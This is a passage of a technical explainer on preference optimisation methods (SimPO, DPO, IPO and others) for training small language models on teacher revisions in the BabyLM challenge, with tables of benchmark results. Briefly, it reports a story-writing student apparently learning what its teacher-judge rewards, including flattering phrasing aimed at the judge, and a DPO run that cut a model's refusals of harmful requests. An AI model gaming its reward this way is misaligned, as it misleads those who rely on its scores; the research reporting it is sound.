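The table also depends on how the program computes the language-modelling term. If the program sums the token losses instead of averaging them, each token of the revision receives 0.2, far more than anything SimPO contributes. Meng and colleagues write the term as a sum in their test but don't give its coefficient. Adding the term to SimPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%, but raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 55.7% to 64.1%.

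### How sensitive SimPO is to its settings

The BabyLM values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the ones Meng and colleagues used for Llama-3-Base, but the learning rate is higher. Charpentier and colleagues set it at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, 83 times the $6 \times 10^{-7}$ that Meng and colleagues chose for that model.

Much smaller changes in the learning rate have had large effects. When Meng and colleagues raised it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from $4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.8% to 53.7%, but its GSM8K score fell from 77.9% to 57.4%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.6% to 54.9%. Gemma-2-9B hardly changed over a similar range.

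Xu and colleagues used the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as BabyLM but a hundredth of the learning rate. They first trained their student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, then trained it on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. SimPO raised the student's average score over five benchmarks from 41.9% to 47.2%, and DPO reached the same score. But SimPO's score is from its best checkpoint, and the run later collapsed. With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 5$, which keeps the margin at 0.5 nats per token, the run collapsed later and its peak score was slightly lower.

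The choice of learning rate also depends on the amount of data. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) uses BabyLM's $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for 100 pairs and $10^{-6}$ for 10,000. One BabyLM round has roughly 13,000 pairs, if a token averages three-quarters of a word.

This doesn't prove that the BabyLM learning rate was too high. Small models usually tolerate larger steps, and the organisers used the same rate to train an ordinary GPT-2 on the corpus. Plotting the average log-probability of revisions and completions during the two SimPO epochs would be a direct check, since both fell rapidly when training collapsed in Xu and colleagues' runs.

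Findings on $\beta$ conflict. *RePO* (2025) reports that SimPO improves steadily as $\beta$ rises from 1 to 10. Meng and colleagues found that a small value worked better for Mistral-Base and a value of 10 worked better for Llama-3-Instruct. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that a larger $\beta$ strengthens the training signal from badly ordered pairs and nearly eliminates it from pairs that are already well separated. Which effect matters more depends on how many pairs of each kind the data contains.

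In Meng and colleagues' experiments, raising $\gamma$ kept increasing the share of unseen pairs that the model ordered correctly, but the quality of its writing first rose and then fell. Papers define $\gamma$ differently, so a copied value may need converting. Im and colleagues write the margin as $\beta\gamma$, so their $\gamma$ corresponds to $\gamma/\beta$ here.

Two studies suggest that SimPO may suit weaker models less well, though neither tested a model as small as BabyLM's. Im and colleagues found that OLMo-7B, the weakest of their three models, did best with SimPO at the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$ they tried, and even then improved less than with DPO. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO scored 38.7% and DPO 49.1%, but at 7 billion, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9%.

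Li's settings make the result at small sizes hard to interpret. The study gives $\beta$ as 0.1 and SimPO's $\gamma$ as 0.5. If SimPO used both, its margin was 5 nats per token, ten times BabyLM's. To meet that margin, the preferred answer's tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable on average as the rejected one's, so the weight would hardly ever fall.

Tuning all three settings takes many training runs. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists four values of $\beta$ and six of $\gamma$ for SimPO, which makes 24 combinations before the learning rate is varied. *SimPER* (2025) removes both constants, so only the learning rate needs tuning, but Fan and colleagues consider its performance unsatisfactory.

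Fan and colleagues' own loss may suit light edits better. It divides the lead by $|a(y_w) + a(y_l)|$, which cancels $\beta$, and trains towards a target $\xi$. For pairs with small gaps, they set $\xi$ at the 95th percentile of the normalised leads measured before training, so the target shrinks when the leads are small. The method beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four models, all trained on separately sampled answers. For revisions, the leads would have to be measured after the imitation stage. Before it, most revisions are likely to have a lower $a$ than the student's own text, so the target could be close to zero or even negative.

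## Why use a revision both as a target and as the preferred response?

Developers use each revision twice to try to make the revision likely and the student's original mistakes unlikely. Imitation alone makes the revision more probable, but often makes the student's original text more probable too. Preference optimisation alone widens the gap between the two texts' probabilities, but can lower both.

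### What imitation does to the original text

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) measured this side effect in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, using human corrections of machine translations. They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual language model, to imitate corrected translations from English into German or Russian. This also made the uncorrected translations more probable, although the model had not trained on them. On unseen texts, the corrected version's lead grew only from 0.049 to 0.073 nats per token in German, and it shrank from 0.161 to 0.133 in Russian because the uncorrected versions gained more.

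The likely reason is that the revision and the original share many words. Training on "the dogs were barking at the postman" also makes "at the postman" more probable after "the dogs was barking". At the verb, making "were" more probable must make other words less probable, but the training loss doesn't specifically penalize "was". If "were" rises from 0.2 to 0.5, "was" could stay at 0.3 while "had" and "ran" become less probable.

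Training a model on one text can also raise the probability of another that has less in common with it. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat to imitate its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The log-probability of its incorrect solutions rose too, and stayed close to that of the correct ones.

### What a preference loss leaves out

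A preference loss uses the difference between two texts, but it only teaches the model to rank them. Berger and colleagues also trained Tower-Base with IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. Before training, the model could barely translate into Russian and often translated its instructions instead of the source text. IPO alone raised its score on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality, from 65 to 73 out of 100, while imitation raised it to 94. A model can rank a corrected translation above an uncorrected one and still be unlikely to write either. The model also had less to learn from with IPO, because 57% of the Russian training translations needed no correction.

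The other weakness is likelihood displacement. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that DPO's loss approaches its minimum as the rejected text's probability approaches zero, whatever happens to the preferred text's probability. Lowering the rejected text's probability can also be the easier way to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities. If the preferred text has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected text 0.1, making the preferred text certain adds only 0.9 nats to the gap, while cutting the rejected text's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6.

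### How the preferred text loses probability

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" and showed that the effect can occur with a single prompt and one-word answers. A language model represents the text so far as a vector, called the *hidden state*, and has another vector for each token in its vocabulary. It scores a token by taking the inner product of that token's vector and the hidden state. If the preferred answer is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", the loss moves the hidden state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector.

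Suppose that in one dimension of these vectors "No" has the value −1, "Never" −2 and "Yes" 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is then +1, so training moves the hidden state towards "Yes". A step of size 1 changes each score by the token's value, with these results:

| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | −1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
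| "Never" (rejected) | −2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| "Yes" | +1 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

The loss has fallen because "No" is now more than five times as probable as "Never", up from twice. But "Yes" has become the most likely answer. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one word's vector from the other's removes much of that shared meaning, and the remainder can point towards the opposite answer.

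Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO to a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. When "No" was preferred to "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, while forms of "Yes" became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When "Yes" was preferred to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" replaced it.

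The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on these requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

For longer texts, they derived a similarity score from the hidden states. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states at each token of the preferred text and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected text, the score is

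$$\langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. In a test of this, models were trained on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The highest-scoring sets caused severe displacement, while the lowest-scoring sets made the preferred texts more probable.

The score tends to be higher when the rejected text is longer than the preferred text. Hidden states in current models nearly always have positive inner products, so each extra rejected token increases the first term. This suggests that under DPO, a revision that shortens the student's text is riskier than one that expands it.

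### Why small edits are a special case

In the same year, Pal and colleagues, who proposed a variant of DPO called DPO-Positive, suggested that pairs with few differences cause displacement. The reason becomes clearer if one follows DPO's effect on "the dogs were barking", preferred to "the dogs was barking", one token at a time:

1. **Before the edit:** the upward and downward pushes on "the dogs" cancel, as for any shared opening under DPO. *TAB-PO* (2026) notes that DPO therefore offers no direct help if the student finds these shared tokens improbable.
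2. **At the edit:** "were" gains probability and "was" loses it, as intended.
3. **After the edit:** "barking" follows "were" in one text and "was" in the other. The push on its score is proportional to one minus its current probability. If that probability is 0.5 after "were" and 0.3 after "was", the upward push is 0.5 and the downward push is 0.7. The two contexts have nearly the same hidden state, so the downward push wins in both.

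Small drops in the probability of many tokens after the edit can outweigh the gain from the correction. If "were" starts at a probability of 0.2, it can add at most 1.6 nats to the revision's log-probability. If 50 later tokens lose 0.05 nats each, they subtract 2.5 nats, so the revision becomes less probable overall even though its lead over the original output has grown.

The evidence on this is mixed. Razin and colleagues found that the number of differing tokens did not predict displacement. The preferred texts gained probability in almost all their sets, however similar the wording. But the answers in their data were written separately, so few pairs would have been as similar as a draft and its correction. Berger and colleagues paired translations with real corrections, and in German, IPO made both versions less probable, though the corrected translations fell only slightly and the uncorrected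 ones fell further.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also lowered the probability of both answers on unseen pairs. *ACPO* (2026) found that in models that process images and text, DPO briefly raised the probability of the preferred answers before steadily lowering it, so an early check would have missed the decline. Im and colleagues found large drops in the probability of a few tokens, which account for a significant part of the displacement.

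*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines the penalty from which DPO is derived. The penalty depends on a function $f(t)$, where $t$ is a text's new probability divided by its probability under the reference copy. A loss can resist displacement only if $f$ has its minimum at $t \geq 1$. DPO doesn't meet this condition, because its function, $f(t) = t\log t$, is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The condition may not be sufficient, and it doesn't apply directly to SimPO, which has no reference copy.

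Pairs of very different texts can also make training unstable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes instability to rejected texts that the model already assigns low probability, because lowering it further produces large, noisy updates. The early BabyLM rounds may contain many such pairs, since after seven epochs of imitation the student would probably assign very low probability to its own near-random first completions.

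### The conflict between clear lessons and stable training

*DCRM* (2025) rates a preference pair by dividing the difference in quality between its two texts by their total difference in wording and probability. By this measure, the ideal edit fixes a serious mistake and changes nothing else, because the student can't then confuse the correction with an irrelevant change. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues favoured minimal revisions for the same reason. But such an edit also leaves the two texts' hidden states very similar, and Razin and colleagues recommend pairs with clearly distinct texts.

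Filtering out similar pairs can discard most of the data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Meta also filtered pairs for Llama 3, but more by quality than by wording, keeping those in which annotators rated one answer clearly better. A developer with few revisions could drop the most similar pairs from preference optimisation and still use the revisions in those pairs for imitation.

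Whether this is worthwhile depends on where the lost probability goes. If "were barking" loses some of its probability to "had started barking", the student's English is no worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that displacement is more dangerous in mathematics, where few answers are correct. Earlier studies found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics.

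### Imitating the revision first

The simplest remedy is to train the model to imitate the revision before training it to prefer the revision to the original. The revision then starts preference training with a higher probability, so it can lose some of that probability without becoming unlikely.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for this order. DPO measures progress from the reference copy, so a pair can lose its influence while the student is still extremely unlikely to write the revision. Learning such a revision through DPO would be very slow. Yang and colleagues conclude that it would be impossible, which is too strong because language models give every text some probability.

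SimPO doesn't stall in this way, but it can still make the revision less probable, so imitation remains useful as a starting point.

Imitating the revision can't replace DPO's downward push on the original output. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's upward push on preferred texts from its downward push on rejected ones. The upward push accounts for most of the model's movement towards the training targets. The downward push mainly affects behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, later in training, and may explain why DPO generalises better than imitation.

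### Keeping the revision probable during preference optimisation

Another remedy is the language-modelling term that BabyLM adds to SimPO, which steadily pushes up the revision's probability. Pang and colleagues added it to DPO, with a weight $\alpha$ of 1. The log-probability of correct solutions to the school problems fell during training with DPO alone but rose with the extra term, and the gap between correct and incorrect solutions still widened. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) uses the same loss and weight to train a model that judges other models' answers.

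Cho and colleagues object that the weight, $\alpha$, is hard to set. In their analysis, a weight of 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, 1 worked well, and 10 moved the model far from its reference copy. They calculate that with $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the added term pushes up the probability of the preferred text at least ten times as strongly as DPO does.

That calculation sums the loss over tokens, whereas Pang and colleagues average it. For a solution of 200 tokens, their added term scales each token's gradient by 1/200, or 0.005, while DPO initially scales it by 0.05, which is ten times as much. The same loss weight can therefore have a very different effect depending on whether a paper sums or averages the loss.

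Meta used a weight of 0.2 for Llama 3 and made another change to stabilise training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that DPO sometimes led the model to repeat the end of its answer or stop abruptly. Meta suspected that the cause was formatting tokens that appear in both answers, because the loss pushes their probability both up and down, so it excluded them from the loss. The same approach could in principle exclude the unchanged words in a revision, although the student would then get no signal from them at this stage.

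In BabyLM, where the weight is also 0.2, the added term has a weaker effect on the revision than SimPO does for most of training, assuming the program averages the term over tokens. SimPO's effect is still five times as strong when the revision just meets the margin. The added term becomes stronger only when the revision's log-probability exceeds the original output's by about 1.6 nats per token.

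DPO-Positive acts only when the preferred text falls below its starting probability. As Cho and colleagues present it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda\max(0, -\Delta(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

where $\Delta$ is again the change in log-probability since the reference copy was frozen and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the preferred text loses 1 nat and the rejected one loses 6. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty cancels the gain and the loss stays at its initial value of 0.69. But if the rejected text loses 20 nats, the loss still falls to 0.22. Cho and colleagues criticise DPO-Positive on these grounds, because a large enough fall in the rejected text can outweigh the penalty. Their own method limits how much the loss can gain from lowering the rejected text.

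Xu and colleagues instead weaken the downward push on the rejected text. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation, uses the simpler loss that SimPO approaches when $\beta$ is close to zero, but multiplies the rejected text's term by 0.8. This kept training stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where equal weights had caused it to collapse. Reducing the weight further, to 0.5 or 0.2, tended to lower the best accuracy because the loss became more like plain imitation.

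### Experiments that separate the two stages

To find out what each use of a revision contributes, researchers need to compare training with imitation only, with preference optimisation only and with both. Berger and colleagues made this comparison for human corrections, Yang and colleagues for corrections by a stronger model, and Pang and colleagues for pairs in which the student wrote both texts.

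Berger and colleagues used 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian examples. Yang and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. For 4,800 prompts, GPT-4V minimally revised any sentences in the model's answers that didn't match the image. The researchers trained the model to imitate the revised answers, then applied DPO. They call this procedure OPA-DPO. Pang and colleagues sampled solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired correct ones with incorrect ones.

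| Experiment | Before training | Imitation only | Preference only | Imitation, then preference | Preference plus language-modelling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, German quality score | 94.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Berger and colleagues, Russian quality score | 65.1 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Yang and colleagues, 7B hallucination rate (lower is better) | 34.7% | 23.2% | 22.6% | 11.6% | Not tested |
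| Yang and colleagues, 13B hallucination rate (lower is better) | 31.8% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 12.8% | Not tested |
| Pang and colleagues, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.6% | 65.2% | 61.8% | 60.3% | 73.1% |
| Pang and colleagues, competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.5% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 10.5% | 17.7% |
| Pang and colleagues, science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 77.8% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 84.8% |

In Berger and colleagues' experiment, the value of imitation depended on what the model could already do. Tower-Base was competent in German, and either imitation or IPO alone achieved most of the improvement. In Russian, imitation supplied nearly all of it, and IPO then added 0.8 points. The combined models scored higher than the human corrections, and the researchers used a smaller version of the same automatic measure to decide when to stop training, so part of the gain may come from features that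 the measure scores highly. Both stages also helped in Russian according to MetricX, a separate measure. In German, imitating before IPO gave almost no benefit when MetricX scored translations without a reference translation.

Their data differ from student revisions in that the uncorrected translations came from other translation systems. Tower-Base was therefore learning to avoid mistakes that it might not have made.

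Yang and colleagues corrected the model's own text. In the 7B model, imitation and DPO each removed about a third of the hallucinations alone, and together they removed two-thirds. Their measurements also support their explanation. Among 200 heavily revised answers, the average log-probability hardly changed after DPO alone but rose significantly when imitation came first.

The gains don't come from revisions alone, because both stages also used a good answer from an existing dataset for each prompt. The preference loss also had extra terms, including one that discouraged a fall in the probability of the preferred answers. Without that term, the 7B model's hallucination rate was 13.2% instead of 11.6%, and 6.7% of its answers got stuck in repetition instead of 0.6%. The combined procedure also made the model more cautious, as it mentioned 47.9% of the objects it should have described, compared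 with 51.6% before training.

A run with both stages also trains for longer than a run with one, so some of its advantage could come from extra training. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Their student reached an average of 41.9% after three epochs of imitation on 78,000 correct solutions. Two more epochs of imitation raised this to 45.8%, while one epoch of Reinforcement Distillation on 53,000 pairs instead raised it to 48.3%. Reinforcement Distillation also raised the average from 45.8% to 49.5% when applied after all five epochs of imitation, although accuracy had by then levelled off on the one benchmark they tracked.

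Those results show what the preference stage adds but not what imitation adds, because Xu and colleagues didn't run the preference stage without imitation. The teacher also wrote the incorrect solutions, so the student was not learning from its own mistakes. *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (2025) tested DPO without imitation on reasoning problems and found that it performed worse than imitation followed by DPO.

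Pang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. Imitating first slightly lowered DPO's accuracy on both mathematics tests, and the log-probability of correct solutions fell more steeply during DPO afterwards. Only adding a language-modelling term to the preference loss produced a large gain on GSM8K, and with that term included, imitating first made no further difference there.

The source of the preferred text may explain the conflict. The student itself wrote most of Pang and colleagues' preferred solutions, so it could already produce them and had less to gain from imitating them. A teacher's revision may be much less probable under the student before training, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the added term is necessary for text from other models.

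BabyLM first trains the model to imitate the revisions, then trains it with SimPO plus the extra term. Berger and colleagues tested the same combination with IPO in place of SimPO, and it had the highest XCOMET-XXL score in both German and Russian. The extra term raised the score by 0.1 points in German and 0.4 in Russian over imitation followed by plain IPO, but only the Russian difference was statistically significant.

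## Did it help in the BabyLM experiments?

The BabyLM results don't show that training on revisions helped. The revision baseline scored 1.1 points higher overall than a plain GPT-2 because it did better on tests of human-likeness, though it did slightly worse on language tasks. Each score comes from a single model, and ordinary changes in training have moved the scores by as much.

### What the benchmark measures

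In 2025, the language score was the average accuracy on six tasks:

- **BLiMP** presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs were barking" and "The dogs was barking". The model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.
- **BLiMP Supplement** does the same for questions and dialogue.
- **EWoK** uses pairs to test knowledge of the physical and social world.
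- **COMPS** tests whether a model extends the properties of a category to its members, using invented words.
- **Entity tracking** describes items moving between boxes and offers five answers about what a box now contains.
- **GLUE** is a set of seven tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, for which the model first gets extra fine-tuning.

The human-likeness score is an average of correlations with human data, multiplied by 100. Two "wug" tests compare the model's preferences with people's, one for the past tense of invented verbs ("veeded", "ved" or "vode" for "veed") and the other for nouns made from invented adjectives. A reading test checks whether people slow down at words to which the model assigns low probability. An age-of-acquisition test checks whether the model learns words in the same order as children.

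The overall score is the mean of the two averages, so a change in one wug test can affect it more than the same change in any language task.

### The 2025 scores

Charpentier and colleagues published these results:

| Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| Revision baseline with SimPO | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Winner of the interaction track | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
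| Best GPT-BERT baseline | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |

GPT-BERT won the previous year's challenge. It is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, and its architecture differs from GPT-2's. Its lead shows that this design suits a small corpus, but is little evidence of whether revisions work, because the organisers didn't train a GPT-BERT on revisions.

Plain GPT-2 is a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture and learning rate as the revision baseline. But the two models learned from different text. Plain GPT-2 made ten passes over 100 million words of human writing, while the revision baseline probably trained on only half of that, plus a similar amount of text by Llama.

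Another of the organisers' models helps estimate roughly how much the missing half of the corpus mattered. A plain GPT-2 trained on a tenth of the corpus scored 49.1 on language tasks, 6.3 points below the one trained on all of it. If every halving of the corpus lowers the score by the same amount, losing half would lower it by about 1.9 points. That estimate is probably too high, since the smaller run also had a tenth as much training in total. The revision baseline lost 1.3 points, so the missing human text could still explain the whole loss.

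The gain in human-likeness is harder to interpret. Mayer Martins and colleagues, who won the interaction track, published scores for each test. Their own student appears twice, before and after it learned from a teacher's scores:

| Test | Plain GPT-2 | Revision baseline | Winner before feedback | Winner after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 74.9% | 72.2% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| BLiMP Supplement | 63.3% | 61.2% | 56.6% | 56.7% |
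| EWoK | 51.7% | 51.9% | 51.4% | 51.4% |
| COMPS | 56.2% | 55.1% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Entity tracking | 31.5% | 28.1% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
| GLUE | 52.2% | 50.4% | 53.1% | 52.5% |
| Wug adjectives | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.701 | 0.711 |
| Wug past tense | 0.073 | 0.179 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Reading, eye tracking | 0.079 | 0.091 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Reading, self-paced | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

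About three-quarters of the revision baseline's gain in human-likeness comes from the past-tense test. Correcting verbs might help there, but the organisers also saw scores on this test, among others, move up and down during training. With only one pair of models to compare, we can't tell whether the gain came from the corrections or from this fluctuation.

The third column gives a better reason for doubt. It shows the winning student before it received any feedback, when it was also a plain GPT-2. It had trained on 90% of the corpus with ten times the baselines' learning rate and a few other changed settings. Its scores average 20.6 for human-likeness and 54.0 for language tasks, or 37.3 overall, so it matched the revision baseline's overall score without a teacher.

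Even the choice of scoring method can change a score by more than the gap in question. The organisers scored each GPT-BERT model both by next-word prediction and by filling in hidden words. One model got 23.8 for human-likeness with the first method and 18.5 with the second.

The pipeline also wrongly gave full marks when a system assigned the same probability to both sentences in a pair, as Papusoi and Nisioi (2025) found in *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*. This inflated the scores of simple word-counting models, but neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so it probably didn't affect the comparison here.

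Charpentier and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, which would show how much of the 1.1-point lead is chance. They also don't report a run without SimPO, which would show what the preference stage adds.

### Learning from scores instead of revisions

In the winning method, the student continues a fixed story opening, "Once upon a time, in a faraway land". Llama then gives the story up to three points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The student learns from the total by *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. For scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ and a story of length $L$, the reward is

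$$R = \frac{1}{1.4}\left(\frac{s_1+s_2+s_3}{9} + 0.4\,\frac{L}{100}\right)$$

plus a term that discourages drifting from the starting model.

The second part rewards length regardless of quality. A story that reaches the 90-token limit gets as much reward from its length as from about three points of the teacher's score. The student with the least prior training (20 million words) mostly learned to write longer stories.

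Students with more training did improve. One that had been trained on 90 million words generated 331,200 stories and averaged 2.3 points out of 9 by the end, more than a student with 500 million words of ordinary training and no feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues conclude that one million words of input in this setting improved storytelling as much as 410 million words of ordinary training.

That comparison leaves out the roughly 20 million words the student wrote. The teacher that gave the rewards also judged the improvement, so the student may have learned what this teacher rewards as well as better storytelling. The most trained student's highest-rewarded story got 8 points, although it is barely coherent. It includes the phrase "you have told us a great story".

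On the BabyLM tests, feedback raised the entity tracking score by 2.8 points but left most other scores unchanged, and the overall score rose by only about 0.3 points. The gain in entity tracking makes sense because keeping track of characters and objects is part of telling a coherent story, but it comes from one run.

### Edited replies in dialogue

ContingentChat, by Salhan and colleagues, is closer to the revision baseline because the teacher supplies text. The student is a 125-million-parameter model with the OPT architecture, which is similar to GPT-2's. For each turn of a telephone conversation, the student writes a reply and the teacher, Llama, writes an improved one. The two replies form a preference pair.

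The researchers compared two losses that, like SimPO, need no reference copy. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) resembles DPO but adds a language-modelling term for the preferred text. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds a comparison of the two texts' odds to ordinary fine-tuning.

The edited replies appeared to help a lot. The student scored 75.7% on BLiMP after CPO and 75.0% after ORPO, compared with 70.5% for the base model. On BLiMP Supplement, the student after CPO scored 12.6 points higher than the base model.

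Much of this gain may come from the choice of starting model. The high-scoring students trained on 1,024-token sequences before the preference stage. CPO students that first trained on 2,048-token sequences scored 71.4% on BLiMP and 54.7% on the supplement, close to the base model's 70.5% and 55.2%. Students that first trained on 4,096-token sequences scored only about 56% on BLiMP with either loss. Salhan and colleagues don't list the 1,024-token model's scores before preference training, so we can't tell how much it improved.

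CPO also had the highest average score on automatic measures of cohesion, such as consistent verb tense and varied vocabulary (0.496, compared with 0.425 for the base model). But these measures were originally meant for written text, not conversation, and one of them, the overlap of content words between sentences, fell.

Human judges then rated ten conversations between Llama and the trained students. They found the 1,024-token students' replies grammatical and cohesive, but not coherent, concise or appropriate. The 4,096-token students failed on all six criteria. The judges didn't rate the base model, so their ratings don't show whether the edits improved the students.

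In a second experiment, the teacher was BlenderBot 3B, a chatbot that the researchers steered towards easier or harder language. They raised the difficulty in steps from elementary to near-native English, and also tried the reverse order. Neither order improved the benchmark scores, which fell slightly over the rounds.

### Real and artificial replies from children

The preferred text doesn't have to come from a teacher. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) compared children's real replies with replies by Llama. They first trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers from the CHILDES archive.

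DPO training used about 18,000 pairs. The preferred text was either the child's actual reply to a caregiver or a reply that Llama-3.2-3B wrote in the role of a child. The rejected text was a random child utterance from elsewhere, so the model wasn't learning from its own mistakes.

They also tried PPO with four different rewards. Two measured how closely the model's reply matched Llama's, in words or in meaning. One used a score from another model, OLMo, and the last used the probability that Llama gave to the reply. To test the results, they measured how often each model preferred a child's real reply to a random one of the same length:

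| Training | Real reply preferred | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 64.3% | 56.1% |
| DPO, children's replies | 68.4% | 55.6% |
| DPO, Llama's replies | 64.9% | 55.5% |
| PPO, matching words | 62.0% | 55.1% |
| PPO, matching meaning | 61.1% | 56.4% |
| PPO, OLMo's score | 60.6% | 55.3% |
| PPO, Llama's probability | 63.7% | 55.1% |
| BabyLM revision baseline | 58.1% | 72.2% |

Only DPO with real replies clearly improved the model's choice of reply, and nothing improved its grammar much. During training, the model learned to separate Llama's replies from random utterances more sharply than it separated real replies from them. That didn't help much on the test, perhaps because Llama's replies were easy to recognise by their style or length. The researchers matched the lengths of the two texts in each pair with a real reply, but couldn't do this for the pairs with Llama's replies.

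A revision baseline could have the same problem, since its preferred texts all come from Llama and its rejected texts from the student. Artificial replies also made this model less human-like, lowering its eye-tracking score from 3.9 to 1.2, while real replies lowered it only to 3.6.

The test favours real replies, however, because it uses the same kind of text. It also disadvantages the revision baseline, because that model was trained on a much broader mix of text. PPO may also have done badly for technical reasons. Training was unstable, the reward from OLMo fell after about 3,000 steps, and Padovani and colleagues describe the work as a pilot without an extensive search for good settings.

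Their GLUE results show that comparing scores across papers can be misleading. They report 67.9% for the revision baseline, while Mayer Martins and colleagues report 50.4% for the same model. A difference in fine-tuning or scoring seems the most likely cause.

### Which caregiver feedback helps with grammar?

The interaction track was motivated partly by how children learn language, which is by talking with people. Caregivers rarely correct grammar explicitly, but their responses may still indicate whether a sentence was well formed. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi, 2026) tested four kinds of response separately, which would be difficult and ethically questionable with children.

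They trained small two-layer models on 100,000, 1 million or 10 million words of speech to children. For each kind of feedback, they trained a reward model on real conversations to predict how caregivers would respond to an utterance, then used PPO to train the student to produce utterances with better predicted responses. They used three random seeds each for initial training, fine-tuning and text generation, so chance affects their results less than it affects the BabyLM scores.

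An automatic classifier judged whether the utterances were grammatical. The table shows the estimated change in the probability of a grammatical utterance, in percentage points, for the two larger training sets:

| Response that the student learned to earn | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| The caregiver doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
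| The caregiver acknowledges the utterance ("okay") | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| The caregiver responds with warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| The caregiver stays close to the child's meaning | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All of these changes are statistically significant except those for acknowledgements. The first result occurs because competent speakers are more likely to reuse a sentence structure if it is correct.

The last result is the most relevant to training on revisions. When a child makes a mistake, caregivers often repeat the sentence in a corrected form. Such a reply stays close to the child's meaning, so the reward model may score it as approval. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reward model could have rewarded ungrammatical sentences as a result. A student trained on revisions would get the corrected sentence itself, so it would at least have the information needed to find the mistake.

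None of these rewards reliably improved scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses a child's vocabulary. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors improved both the benchmark scores and the students' own sentences, so reinforcement learning can raise these scores if the reward is precise enough.

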